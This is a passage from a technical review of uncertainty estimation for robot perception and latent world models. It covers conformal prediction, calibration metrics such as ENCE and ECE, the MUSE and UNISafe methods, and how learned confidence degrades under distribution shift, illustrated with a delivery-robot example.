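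A heuristic can still help find bad estimates. Zhu and colleagues compared five methods on the same MASt3R network, using two indoor datasets and one outdoor dataset. They ranked the points from most to least uncertain according to each method. Their sparsification score measures how far this ranking falls short of the ideal ranking, which is by actual error, so a perfect score is zero.

| Method | Time per image pair | Sparsification score (lower is better) | Rank correlation with error |
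|---|---|---|---|
| MASt3R's own confidence | 49 ms | 0.205 | 0.41 |
| Predicted Gaussian variance | 70 ms | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| Evidential (Trust3R) | 81 ms | 0.168 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 317 ms | 0.092 | 0.46 |
| Dropout, 16 runs | 1,226 ms | 0.273 | 0.26 |

The ensemble's large lead in the sparsification score comes mostly from the outdoor data. On the indoor datasets, the ensemble and Trust3R were close, and each was ahead on one. Dropout was the slowest method and the worst. With a computer as fast as the one in the test, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel about 0.5 m while waiting for the ensemble and 1.8 m while waiting for dropout.

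These scores all measure ranking. A method that understated every error tenfold would score just as well, so the table cannot show whether a 9 m drive is safe. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty identifies the edges of transparent objects. On the standard measure, where random guessing scores 0.5, Trust3R scored 0.48 and MASt3R's own confidence scored 0.45, so neither would warn the delivery robot about glass.

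### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any estimator by comparing earlier outputs with known answers. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) gives the rule. The engineer computes a score for each of $L$ calibration cases, such as the size of its error, and sorts the scores. For coverage of $1-\delta$, the bound is the score in position

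$$p = \lceil (1-\delta)(L+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the delivery robot's network outputs a distance and a standard deviation, and that an engineer checks 19 of its estimates with a tape measure. Dividing each error by the stated standard deviation gives 19 scores. The lowest 13 lie between 0.1 and 1.5, and the other six are 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.6.

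For a 90% interval, $p$ is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th score is 2.8. If the network now outputs 11.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the interval is 11.6 ± 1.4 m, or 10.2–13.0 m. The usual Gaussian interval would extend only 1.64 standard deviations, or 0.8 m, each way. Such intervals would have contained the true distance in 13 of the 19 calibration cases.

The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a combined ranking with the 19 calibration scores. It exceeds the 18th calibration score only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 10%. The errors need not be Gaussian, and the network's standard deviation need not be right, although a poor one makes the intervals less informative. With fewer than nine calibration cases, $p$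 is larger than the number of scores, and the rule can guarantee 90% coverage only with an infinitely wide interval.

The method needs only one multiplication at run time. Most of the effort goes into collecting the known answers. The interval covers the total error without separating noise from lack of knowledge. The 90% coverage is an average over all cases, so coverage on glass could still be very poor. The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift.

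A moving robot complicates matters because its successive errors are related. In *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026) calibrate the covariance of Kalman-type filters on whole trajectories with known states, and distinguish coverage at each moment from coverage of an entire trajectory. If a robot had 90% coverage at each of 100 steps and the errors were independent, the true state would stay inside the intervals throughout only about 0.003% of drives. An engineer can get 90% coverage of entire drives by scoring each calibration drive by its worst moment, which makes the intervals wider. Weisman and colleagues also explain that adjusting the bound after each result, a common remedy for changing conditions, rarely suits state estimation because it requires the true state soon after each estimate,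 and a robot seldom learns it.

### Two scores for a stated uncertainty

Levi and colleagues introduced the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) to check whether stated errors are the right size. The method sorts the estimates by stated uncertainty, divides them into $M$ equal groups, and compares the typical stated error in each group $j$, $\text{RMV}_j$ (the root of the mean variance), with the actual root mean square error, $\text{RMSE}_j$.

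$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{|\text{RMSE}_j - \text{RMV}_j|}{\text{RMV}_j}$$

If one group has a stated error of 0.2 m and an actual error of 0.3 m, and another has a stated error of 1.0 m and an actual error of 0.9 m, the differences divided by the stated errors are 0.5 and 0.1. The ENCE is their average, 0.3. A perfect score is 0.

An estimator that overstates its errors cannot score worse than 1, however large the overstatement, while an overconfident estimator's score has no upper limit. Levi and colleagues also note that an estimator that always outputs the same uncertainty can score 0 if that uncertainty is right on average, although it gives no warning about any particular estimate. They therefore also report how much the stated uncertainties vary.

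The ENCE also depends on the number of groups. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) shows that for well-calibrated data it grows with the square root of the number of groups, because smaller groups have noisier averages. In Pernot's simulation, 5,000 perfectly calibrated estimates in 36 groups have an ENCE of about 0.05. He advises comparing scores only when the grouping is the same.

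Log-likelihood is the average log of the probability density that the estimator gave to the true value, so higher is better. It scores each estimate individually, without groups, but combines accuracy and calibration in one number. Suppose one estimator has typical errors of 1 m and reports an uncertainty of 1 m, while another has typical errors of 0.3 m and reports 0.15 m. Their average log-likelihoods are about −1.42 and −1.02, so the second scores better even though its errors are twice the reported size. Its ENCE would be 1, against 0 for the first. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) gives examples, even in simple linear regression, where log-likelihood ranks forecasts differently from root mean squared error.

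### MUSE

MUSE (Kim et al., May 2026) uses a Gaussian likelihood to learn the errors of an existing odometry system. Its inputs are stereo camera images, inertial sensor readings, and the odometry system's position and orientation estimates, with their covariance if available. It processes 100 estimates at a time, so it can detect warning signs that develop over several frames, such as a sudden jolt followed by blurred images. For each estimate, it outputs a 6 × 6 covariance and a mean error, which can serve as a correction. The mean error has three components for position and three for rotation.

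A covariance matrix must not imply a negative variance in any direction, and a network that output the entries directly could break this rule. With variances of 1 and 1 and a covariance of 2, for example, the difference between the two components would have a variance of 1 + 1 − 4 = −2. MUSE avoids the problem by building the matrix through an LDL decomposition:

$$\Sigma = LDL^\top$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix whose six entries are exponentials of network outputs, so they are always positive. $L$ has ones on its diagonal, zeros above it, and 15 unrestricted network outputs below it. Any 21 outputs therefore give a valid covariance. In two dimensions, diagonal entries of 4 and 1 in $D$ and a value of 0.5 below the diagonal of $L$ give variances of 4 and 2 and a covariance of 2.

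Kim and colleagues train the mean with a loss based on the distance between the corrected and true poses, and the covariance with a separate loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. They report that training was more stable than with a joint loss. This may be partly because the gradient on badly fitted means weakens under a joint loss, but they do not test that.

MUSE was trained on four of the five EuRoC machine-hall flights and tested on the fifth, with four odometry systems. The table shows the ENCE when MUSE predicts only a covariance and leaves the estimate uncorrected.

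| Odometry system | Baseline | MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| MSCKF | 0.904 | 0.138 |
| VINS-Fusion | 0.497 | 0.300 |
| DPVO | 0.135 | 0.123 |
| ORB-SLAM 3 | 0.080 | 0.097 |

The baseline for the MSCKF, the Kalman filter from the previous section, is its own covariance, and MUSE's is far better. Each of the other three baselines is a Gaussian fitted to the errors at each time step. For ORB-SLAM 3, this baseline has a lower ENCE than MUSE and the same log-likelihood. Kim and colleagues do not specify which flights the errors came from. If they came from the test flight, the fit used information that no robot has in flight. The paper also does not give the number of groups used to compute the ENCE, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.080 and 0.097 is due to chance.

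The ENCE in this test mainly reflects how well the position uncertainty is calibrated. It adds the variances of position in metres and rotation in radians. The MSCKF's typical errors were 0.063 m and 0.008 rad, so rotation contributes about 2% of the total squared error, and a badly wrong rotation uncertainty would hardly change the score.

The results come from one test flight in the same hall as the training flights, so they are weak evidence about other places. The 100-frame segments used for scoring also overlap, so they are not independent tests. Kim and colleagues collected a harder dataset of 145 flights in a small arena, with changing light and a person walking in and out of view. On this dataset, with corrections switched on, MUSE's ENCE was 0.42 for flights with a constant heading and 0.38 for flights in which the drone faced its direction of travel. These scores were better than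 those of an earlier learned method (0.63 and 0.52) but much worse than MUSE's best results on EuRoC. Leaving out the inertial sensor improved the ENCE on the second group from 0.38 to 0.36 but raised the position error from 4 cm to 5 cm.

MUSE processes a window of 100 estimates in under 3 ms on a workstation graphics card. Kim and colleagues leave connecting it to planning and control for future work, so their results do not show whether a drone would fly more safely with MUSE's covariance than with the filter's.

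## What can confidence mean for a latent state?

The scores in the previous section compare an estimate with a true value, such as a distance measured with a tape. But many world models plan with a latent state, and nobody can measure the true value of a latent vector. An engineer who wants a confidence for a latent state must first decide what that confidence should be about.

### Predicted and corrected latents

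Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which they compare to a non-linear Kalman filter. The Dreamer family of learning agents is built on it. In DreamerV3, the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, the latent state has two parts. One is a memory vector $h_t$, which the network computes without randomness, and the other is a random part $z_t$. Each step has three stages:

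$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The model first updates its memory with the last latent and the last action $a_{t-1}$, then computes a predicted distribution $p$ for the new latent. When the camera image $x_t$ arrives, an encoder computes a corrected distribution $q$. In the corridor example, $p$ corresponds to the filter's prediction of 10.0 m with a variance of 4 m², and $q$ to its new estimate of 11.6 m with a variance of 0.8 m². When the planner tries out future actions, there are no images, so the model feeds its own predictions back in and uses only $p$.

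Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues found that their latent state needed a deterministic part to carry information reliably over many steps and a random part to represent several possible futures.

Training rewards the model for reconstructing the image from the latent. It also penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $q$ and $p$, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The penalty pulls the prediction towards the corrected latent. It also pulls the corrected latent towards the prediction, with a tenth of the weight, so the encoder learns to produce latents that are easy to predict.

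### Why the spread is not an error bar

Suppose one component of the latent is Gaussian. If the encoder and predictor multiplied it by 10 and the later layers divided it by 10, its variance would be 100 times larger, but every reconstruction and loss would stay the same. Training therefore doesn't determine the scale of the variance.

The spread also depends on conventions. The decoder in the 2018 model assumes a variance of 1 for every pixel, a value nobody measured. If a single pixel equals the latent plus noise, and the latent's predicted variance is 1, this assumption gives a corrected variance of 0.5, whereas an assumed pixel variance of 0.01 would give about 0.01.

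DreamerV3 replaces the Gaussian with a set of categorical variables, so spread is measured by entropy rather than variance. To keep training stable, Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into each variable. A common size is 32 variables of 32 classes each, so their total entropy cannot fall below about 2.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), however predictable the scene is. They also switch off the KL penalty when the divergence is below 1 nat, so training does not reduce the divergence further.

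Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, report that in their tests an RSSM's predicted distribution did not give calibrated aleatoric uncertainty. They point out that the model's random part is trained to sample the next state, not to measure noise.

### Decoding a physical variable

An engineer can restore the units by training another network to estimate a physical quantity from the latent state. If the delivery robot's logs include true wall distances, this network can learn to output a distance with a variance, and the engineer can check both with a tape measure. All the calibration methods from the previous section then apply.

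A readout covers only labelled quantities, so a distance readout does not indicate a wet floor. It can also turn a wrong latent into a plausible distance. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose world model had no training data of the car entering a danger zone. When the model predicted the result of driving in, the car jumped to a safe position in the predicted images. A position readout would have returned that safe position too. Liu and colleagues call a confident but wrong safety check like this a "predictive safety illusion".

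### Surprise

The KL divergence between the corrected and predicted distributions is often called surprise. It plays a similar role to the normalised innovation squared (NIS) in a Kalman filter. For one Gaussian component it is

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + (\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

In the corridor, the reading of 12.0 m gives a surprise of 0.72 nats and the reading of 18.0 m gives 5.5 nats. Rescaling the latent does not change these values, so surprise is more useful than the spread.

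Surprise detects a mismatch between the model's prediction and the latest image. It is available only after the image arrives, so a planner cannot use it to evaluate an action the robot has not yet taken. It also rises for harmless, unpredictable events, such as a person opening a door. Like the NIS, it misses errors that the prediction and the encoder share.

No chi-square table supplies a threshold for surprise in a learned latent. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid choosing a threshold by comparing divergences within the model. They rerun it with an empty memory $h_0$ and treat an observation as normal if

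$$\text{KL}\big(q(h,x)\,\|\,p(h)\big) + \text{KL}\big(q(h,x)\,\|\,q(h_0,x)\big) \le \text{KL}\big(q(h,x)\,\|\,p(h_0)\big)$$

The left side adds the effect of removing the image to the effect of removing the memory, and the right side is the effect of removing both. Suppose the three terms are 2, 1 and 6 nats on a familiar drive. If something changes and the first term rises to 5.5, the left side becomes 6.5, which exceeds the right side's 6, and the rule flags the observation. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated control tasks, with changes such as added lava and invisible cars. They report an advantage over an earlier detector that needs a hand-tuned threshold. None of these tests involved a physical robot.

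### Disagreement among dynamics models

Each network in an ensemble predicts the next latent state from the current one and a candidate action, so disagreement among the networks can warn of an unreliable prediction before the robot acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) helped establish this approach with PETS, which samples possible futures from an ensemble. On a simulated running task, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading method that learns without a dynamics model and 125 times fewer than another. This shows that the ensemble helps learning, but not that the size of the disagreement matches the size of the error.

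The variance of the ensemble's predictions depends on the latent's arbitrary scale. Seo and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their mixture. Rescaling the latent does not change this score, and the score also depends on how confident each network is. If two networks predict latent values 2 units apart, for example, the variance of their means is 1 regardless of their confidence. The Jensen–Rényi score is 0.69 if each network gives a standard deviation of 0.1, because the predictions barely overlap, and 0.02 if each gives a standard deviation of 5.

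Errors that all the networks share still go unnoticed. Seo and colleagues warn that a world model can be imprecise or biased even on familiar transitions, where the networks agree.

### Latent density and feature collapse

A density model learns which latents were common in training and flags rare ones. It can miss cases like the car that jumped to safety, because the latent after the jump was an ordinary one.

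Seo and colleagues measured this problem in a simulation where they could compute the correct answer. A safety check based on the density of the latent alone identified only 56% of the unsafe states. Using the density of the latent and action together raised this to 87%, and ensemble disagreement identified 95%. (Their appendix describes the 56% as a problem of false alarms on safe states. But loosening the disagreement threshold lowers the same score, so it must count missed dangers.)

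The encoder can cause the same problem with a real image. In feature collapse, it maps an unfamiliar scene onto the latent of a familiar one. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a confidence computed from the features will then be high for both. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), a network trained for a task can discard much of its input when shortcuts work well enough on the training data. The paper concludes that collapse makes it impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from high-level features.

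Suppose the delivery robot's encoder maps a glass wall to the same latent as an open corridor, and the model had predicted an open corridor. The predicted and corrected distributions agree, so the surprise is low. The latent's density is typical, and the ensemble members agree because the latent and action they receive are familiar. The readout returns a long, clear distance. Every check works as designed, but none receives any information about the glass.

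Researchers have tried to prevent collapse by constraining the encoder. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), regularising the feature space separated the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which otherwise overlapped. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) adds a reconstruction loss so that the latent keeps more of the input. A Dreamer-type RSSM already has such a loss, which should help, but a faint reflection changes few pixels and so adds little to the loss.

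Comparing the camera image with the image decoded from the latent may still reveal the glass, because this check uses the original pixels. In effect, it measures surprise by how unlikely the image is under the model. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) found only slight differences between this measure and the KL divergence on sequences that violate physical expectations, but the two could differ greatly under feature collapse.

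### A latent safety filter

Seo and colleagues use disagreement among neural networks' predictions to decide when to override a robot's actions. Their system, UNISafe, starts with a Dreamer-type world model and a classifier that detects known failures, such as a fallen block, from the latent state. They then train an ensemble of 5 or 10 small networks to predict the next latent state.

They use conformal prediction to set the disagreement threshold, applying it to whole trajectories because the steps within a trajectory are not exchangeable. In their hardware test, they held out 30 trajectories, took the 90th percentile of the disagreement within each, and set the threshold $\epsilon$ to the 28th smallest of the 30 values. For a new trajectory from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps fall below the threshold. They rejected the simpler option of using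 each trajectory's maximum because noise in the disagreement pushed the threshold too high and the filter missed unfamiliar steps.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not ensure that the filter will catch any given share of unfamiliar steps. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. According to the formula Seo and colleagues give, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for sets of 30 trajectories and about 1 point for sets of 500, the number used in their car simulation.

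The filter treats unfamiliar steps as failures. Let $\ell_{\text{known}}$ be the classifier's safety margin, which is negative in a known failure, and let $u$ be the disagreement. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the combined margin and the safety value are

$$\ell = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}},\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}, \qquad V = \min\{\ell,\ \max_a V_{\text{next}}(a)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. $V$ is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If the current margin is 0.4 but every available action leads to an unfamiliar state with a margin of −0.1, $V$ is at most −0.1, so the filter has to intervene earlier to keep the robot out of this position.

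At run time, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action and allows it if $V$ stays above a small positive limit. Otherwise it substitutes a learned fallback action. If the ensemble's predictions for the fallback also disagree, the robot halts and requests human help.

The first tests used a simulated car moving at a constant 1 m/s with three steering commands. In one test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the training data was 1,000 expert trajectories and 50 random ones. A filter that used only the known failures classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe raised the share of safe drives from 63% to 82%. But across about 10,000 starting positions, the filters were about equal, at 98% and 97%. With 500 random trajectories instead of 50, both filters classified states equally well, so UNISafe's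 benefit depended on gaps in the data.

In a test where the training data contained no failures, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states identified from 95% to 43%.

In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

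| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With latent density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| With variance of ensemble means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| With Jensen–Rényi score (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the rate with plain ensemble variance was 2 points lower, a gap that could be chance. UNISafe's clearer advantage is that the arm finished the task more often, though UNISafe still overrode more than a third of all actions. When Seo and colleagues varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 22% with UNISafe and 49% with the known failures only.

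In the third task, a real robot arm played Jenga by pulling a block from a tower and placing it on top. The training data contained 720 trajectories, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Four of the 50 replays failed with UNISafe, compared with 41 with the filter that covers only known failures, even though that filter had a stricter limit. The replays show that UNISafe can stop bad actions, but they don't measure how often it would obstruct good ones. A human operator could still tilt and extract blocks with UNISafe on, but the paper gives only examples of this and no success rate.

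The block arrangement was fixed. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing distracts its cameras. The halt rule is for cases where this assumption fails. They show it working in several examples but give no error rate, and they do not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Calibrated confidence in a video world model

Video world models predict future camera images from a robot's planned actions. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called C³ to add a confidence to each small part of the predicted video. The video model works in the latent space of an image encoder that is already trained, so encoding the real video from later in the trajectory supplies the missing ground truth for the predicted latent. A small network called a probe learns the probability that each element of the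 predicted latent is within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of this ground truth.

One version of the probe is trained to minimize the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the element was close enough and 0 otherwise. If 70% of similar elements are close enough, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21 and stating 0.9 gives 0.25. Stating the true frequency gives the lowest average score, so the loss rewards calibration.

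Mei and colleagues trained the system on two public collections of robot-arm recordings, Bridge and DROID, and tested it on 110 and 83 further trajectories. They also recorded 50 trajectories on a real arm under unfamiliar conditions, ten each with a changed background, lighting, amount of clutter, target object or gripper appearance. To measure calibration, they grouped the predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was about 7 percentage points on DROID and 10 points under the unfamiliar conditions. The second result is encouraging, but it comes from only 50 trajectories, and the method's theoretical guarantee of calibration covers only data like the training data.

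As with the ENCE, a small average gap does not show that confidence is lower where error is larger. For the version with an adjustable $\varepsilon$, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.17 on Bridge and −0.15 on DROID. For a version with a fixed $\varepsilon$, it was −0.37 on Bridge. In a separate comparison, the variance among generated videos tracked error slightly better than C³ did (absolute correlations of 0.42 and 0.36), but measuring it requires generating the video several times.

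The distance $\varepsilon$ is in latent units. To show that latent error is meaningful, Mei and colleagues compare it with three standard image-quality scores and find correlations with magnitudes from 0.54 to 0.83. One correlation has the opposite sign from the one they say they expect, which may be a misprint. Even if latent error matched image quality perfectly, a planner could not use it to distinguish an error in the gripper's position from an error in the colour of the wall behind it. Mei and colleagues turn the confidence into heat maps that a person can inspect, but do not test it in a planner.

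## Does learned confidence hold when conditions change?

Every learned confidence described so far is based on past cases, and a robot will eventually meet cases unlike them. The corridor lights may fail, someone may replace a plaster wall with glass, or the company may send the robot to another building. Liu and colleagues want high uncertainty to trigger caution, but they cite evidence that "confidence can fail under shift". If it does, the robot may not become cautious when it most needs to.

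Learned confidence can fail in several ways when conditions change. It can lose its calibration, so that estimates with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 60% of the time. It can lose its ranking, so that wrong estimates no longer get lower confidence than right ones. Or it can stay as high as it was in the old conditions, giving no warning of the change. An engineer can repair lost calibration with fresh data if the ranking survives, but without a ranking, rescaling only makes the confidence equally vague for right and wrong estimates. There is strong evidence that calibration gets worse in new conditions. Ranking and warning usually only weaken, but for some inputs they disappear.

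### The works behind the claim

Liu and colleagues cite three works, all several years old. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested classifiers of images and documents. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the same kind of average gap between confidence and accuracy as in the test of C³. For $n$ predictions sorted by confidence into groups $B_m$, it is

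$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much older five-layer design. This is partly because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. During one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the likelihood of the right answers got worse.

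Temperature scaling was the most effective remedy, reducing the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant $T$, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose $T$ using data held out from training. If the raw scores of two possible answers differ by 4, the network's confidence is 98%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 88%. With only two possible answers, temperature scaling can improve calibration but can't change how predictions are ranked.

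Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, so their experiments contain no shift. They show that an accurate network can be badly calibrated even without a shift, and that a little data from the same conditions usually fixes this.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well a network's confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and their result is partly encouraging. They took the probability of the network's chosen answer as its confidence. Their main score, the AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar example gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%.

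| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Mean confidence on unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 categories | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Photographs in 100 categories | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 92% | 85% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

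The confidence is badly misleading as a probability, since a digit classifier can be 91% sure which digit it sees in random noise. But it still tends to be less confident on noise than on real digits, so its confidence helps to tell them apart. The weakest result is for weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the newspaper text. A robot's confidence may be similarly poor at revealing small changes, such as slightly dimmer lamps.

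A good AUROC can also come with many false alarms. On the photographs in ten categories, the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, but only 5% of the answers were wrong. Averaged over possible thresholds, about 43% of the flagged images were real errors. A robot that stopped for every flagged image would often stop unnecessarily. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the method a general-purpose baseline that is hard to surpass.

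The remaining citation, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), surveys methods that use a robot's own data to improve its controller while keeping safety guarantees. It is relevant to what a robot should do about uncertainty, but it does not test whether a network's confidence holds when conditions change.

### Eighty distortions

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by measuring calibration as the data moved away from the training conditions. They trained classifiers of images, text and online advertisements, and compared a plain network with temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. The correct label for a blurred photograph of a dog is still "dog", so they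 could compute the ECE for all 80 versions of the test images.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions became stronger. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE for mild distortions and a significantly higher one for strong distortions, though it still improved on the plain network. Ensembles and dropout tended to do better, and ensembles were the best calibrated under strong distortion. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble of ten networks did better only because it had more parameters. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no similar benefit. An ensemble of five gave most of the gain of a larger one.

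In the same experiments, the high-confidence predictions of ensembles and dropout on distorted photographs were more accurate than those of the other methods, so confidence was still some guide to which predictions to keep. Results on completely unfamiliar inputs were mixed. Classifiers trained on handwritten digits mostly gave high confidence to typeface characters, which provided almost no warning that the inputs were unfamiliar. Ensembles trained on photographs did better on pictures of house numbers, spreading their probability over many answers.

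The networks in these tests are small by 2026 standards, and they choose among categories instead of estimating a distance or a pose, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a modern robot. The comparison between methods is more useful because it shows that good calibration on familiar data does not predict good calibration on distorted data.

### Extrapolation, shared errors and old temperatures

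One reason for the failure is the way networks extrapolate. Hendrycks and Gimpel point to the softmax function, which uses exponentials to turn raw scores into probabilities, so a small increase in a score can change the probabilities a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector decides whether a corridor is clear from a single learned feature $x$, and that the raw scores for "clear" and "blocked" differ by $2x$. In the training images, $x$ was always between −2 and 2, so the highest confidence was 98%. A glass wall now gives $x = 6$, and the confidence rises above 99.999%, although the detector has never seen an image like this one. The score difference keeps growing linearly outside the training range, so confidence increases with distance from the decision boundary. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 would lower the confidence only to 99.8%.

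An ensemble helps less when its members share errors, and the effect is easy to calculate. If each of $K$ networks has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, then on average

$$\text{spread} = \frac{K-1}{K}(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{error variance of the mean} = \Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)\sigma^2$$

An ensemble of five networks estimates a distance, and each network has a typical error of 1 m. If their errors are independent, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.89 m and their average has a typical error of 0.45 m, so the spread overstates the average's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the spread falls to 0.28 m and the average's typical error rises to 0.96 m, so the spread understates it. A change of conditions could well raise the correlation, although the results of Ovadia and colleagues suggest that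 ensemble members still differ enough under ordinary image distortions to be useful.

Recalibration fails for the simpler reason that it fits its correction to the conditions in which the training data was collected. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes temperature scaling as choosing a single parameter to fit a held-out portion of that data. Suppose the detector's uncorrected confidence is 95% but it is right 85% of the time. A temperature of about 1.7 lowers the confidence to 85%. If the lamps then fail and the detector is right only 60% of the time with the same raw scores, its corrected confidence is still 85%. That is 25 points too high, compared with 35 points without the correction. Temperature scaling reduces the error here but does not remove it, as in the experiments with distorted photographs.

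Finally, the confidence cannot respond to a difference that never reaches it, as happens with feature collapse.

### Exchangeability

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about how a network extrapolates, but it also depends on old cases. The 19 distance estimates that the engineer checked with a tape measure are exchangeable with a new one if, for instance, all 20 are random draws from the same set of drives. If the 19 come from one building and the new estimate comes from a building with more glass, a large error is more likely, and the true distance will fall outside the 90% interval more than 10% of the time. The bound stays at 2.8 stated standard deviations because its calculation uses no data from the new building.

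As with the plaster and glass walls earlier, how much coverage falls depends on how common the new condition is and how badly the intervals fit it. Suppose that 30% of deployment cases come from a condition where coverage is only 50%, and that the rest keep 90%. Overall coverage is then

$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 78\%$$

The share of misses rises from 10% to 22%, and about two thirds of them occur in the new condition. Even if every interval in that condition missed, overall coverage would not fall below 63%. But overall coverage is an average across conditions, and a robot that enters a dark basement and stays for an hour has only 50% coverage during that hour.

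There are two well-known repairs. The first gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Each case with input $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common such inputs are now than they were before. The bound becomes the smallest score at which the cases up to that point hold 90% of the total weight. The new case has a weight too, and the rule places it last because its score is unknown.

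Suppose two of the 19 measured walls, those with scores of 2.8 and 3.6, were glass. Glass makes up 10% of the walls in the old building and 50% in the new one. Each measured glass wall then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each measured plaster wall gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. For a new plaster wall, the bound rises from 2.8 to 3.6. For a new glass wall, the 19 measured walls hold only about 80% of the total weight, so the rule can guarantee 90% coverage only with an infinitely wide interval. About 45 measured walls in the same proportions would be enough for a finite interval.

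The guarantee for weighting requires that only the mix of inputs has changed, so glass must cause the same errors in both buildings. The engineer must also know the weights, which are hard to determine when the input is a camera image rather than one of two kinds of wall. The old data must include every kind of input the robot will meet. If only the new building has mirrors, the old data contains no mirror cases to give more weight to.

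The second repair, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the intervals after each result. If the target is a miss rate of $\alpha$, the working rate $\alpha_t$ changes at each step by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

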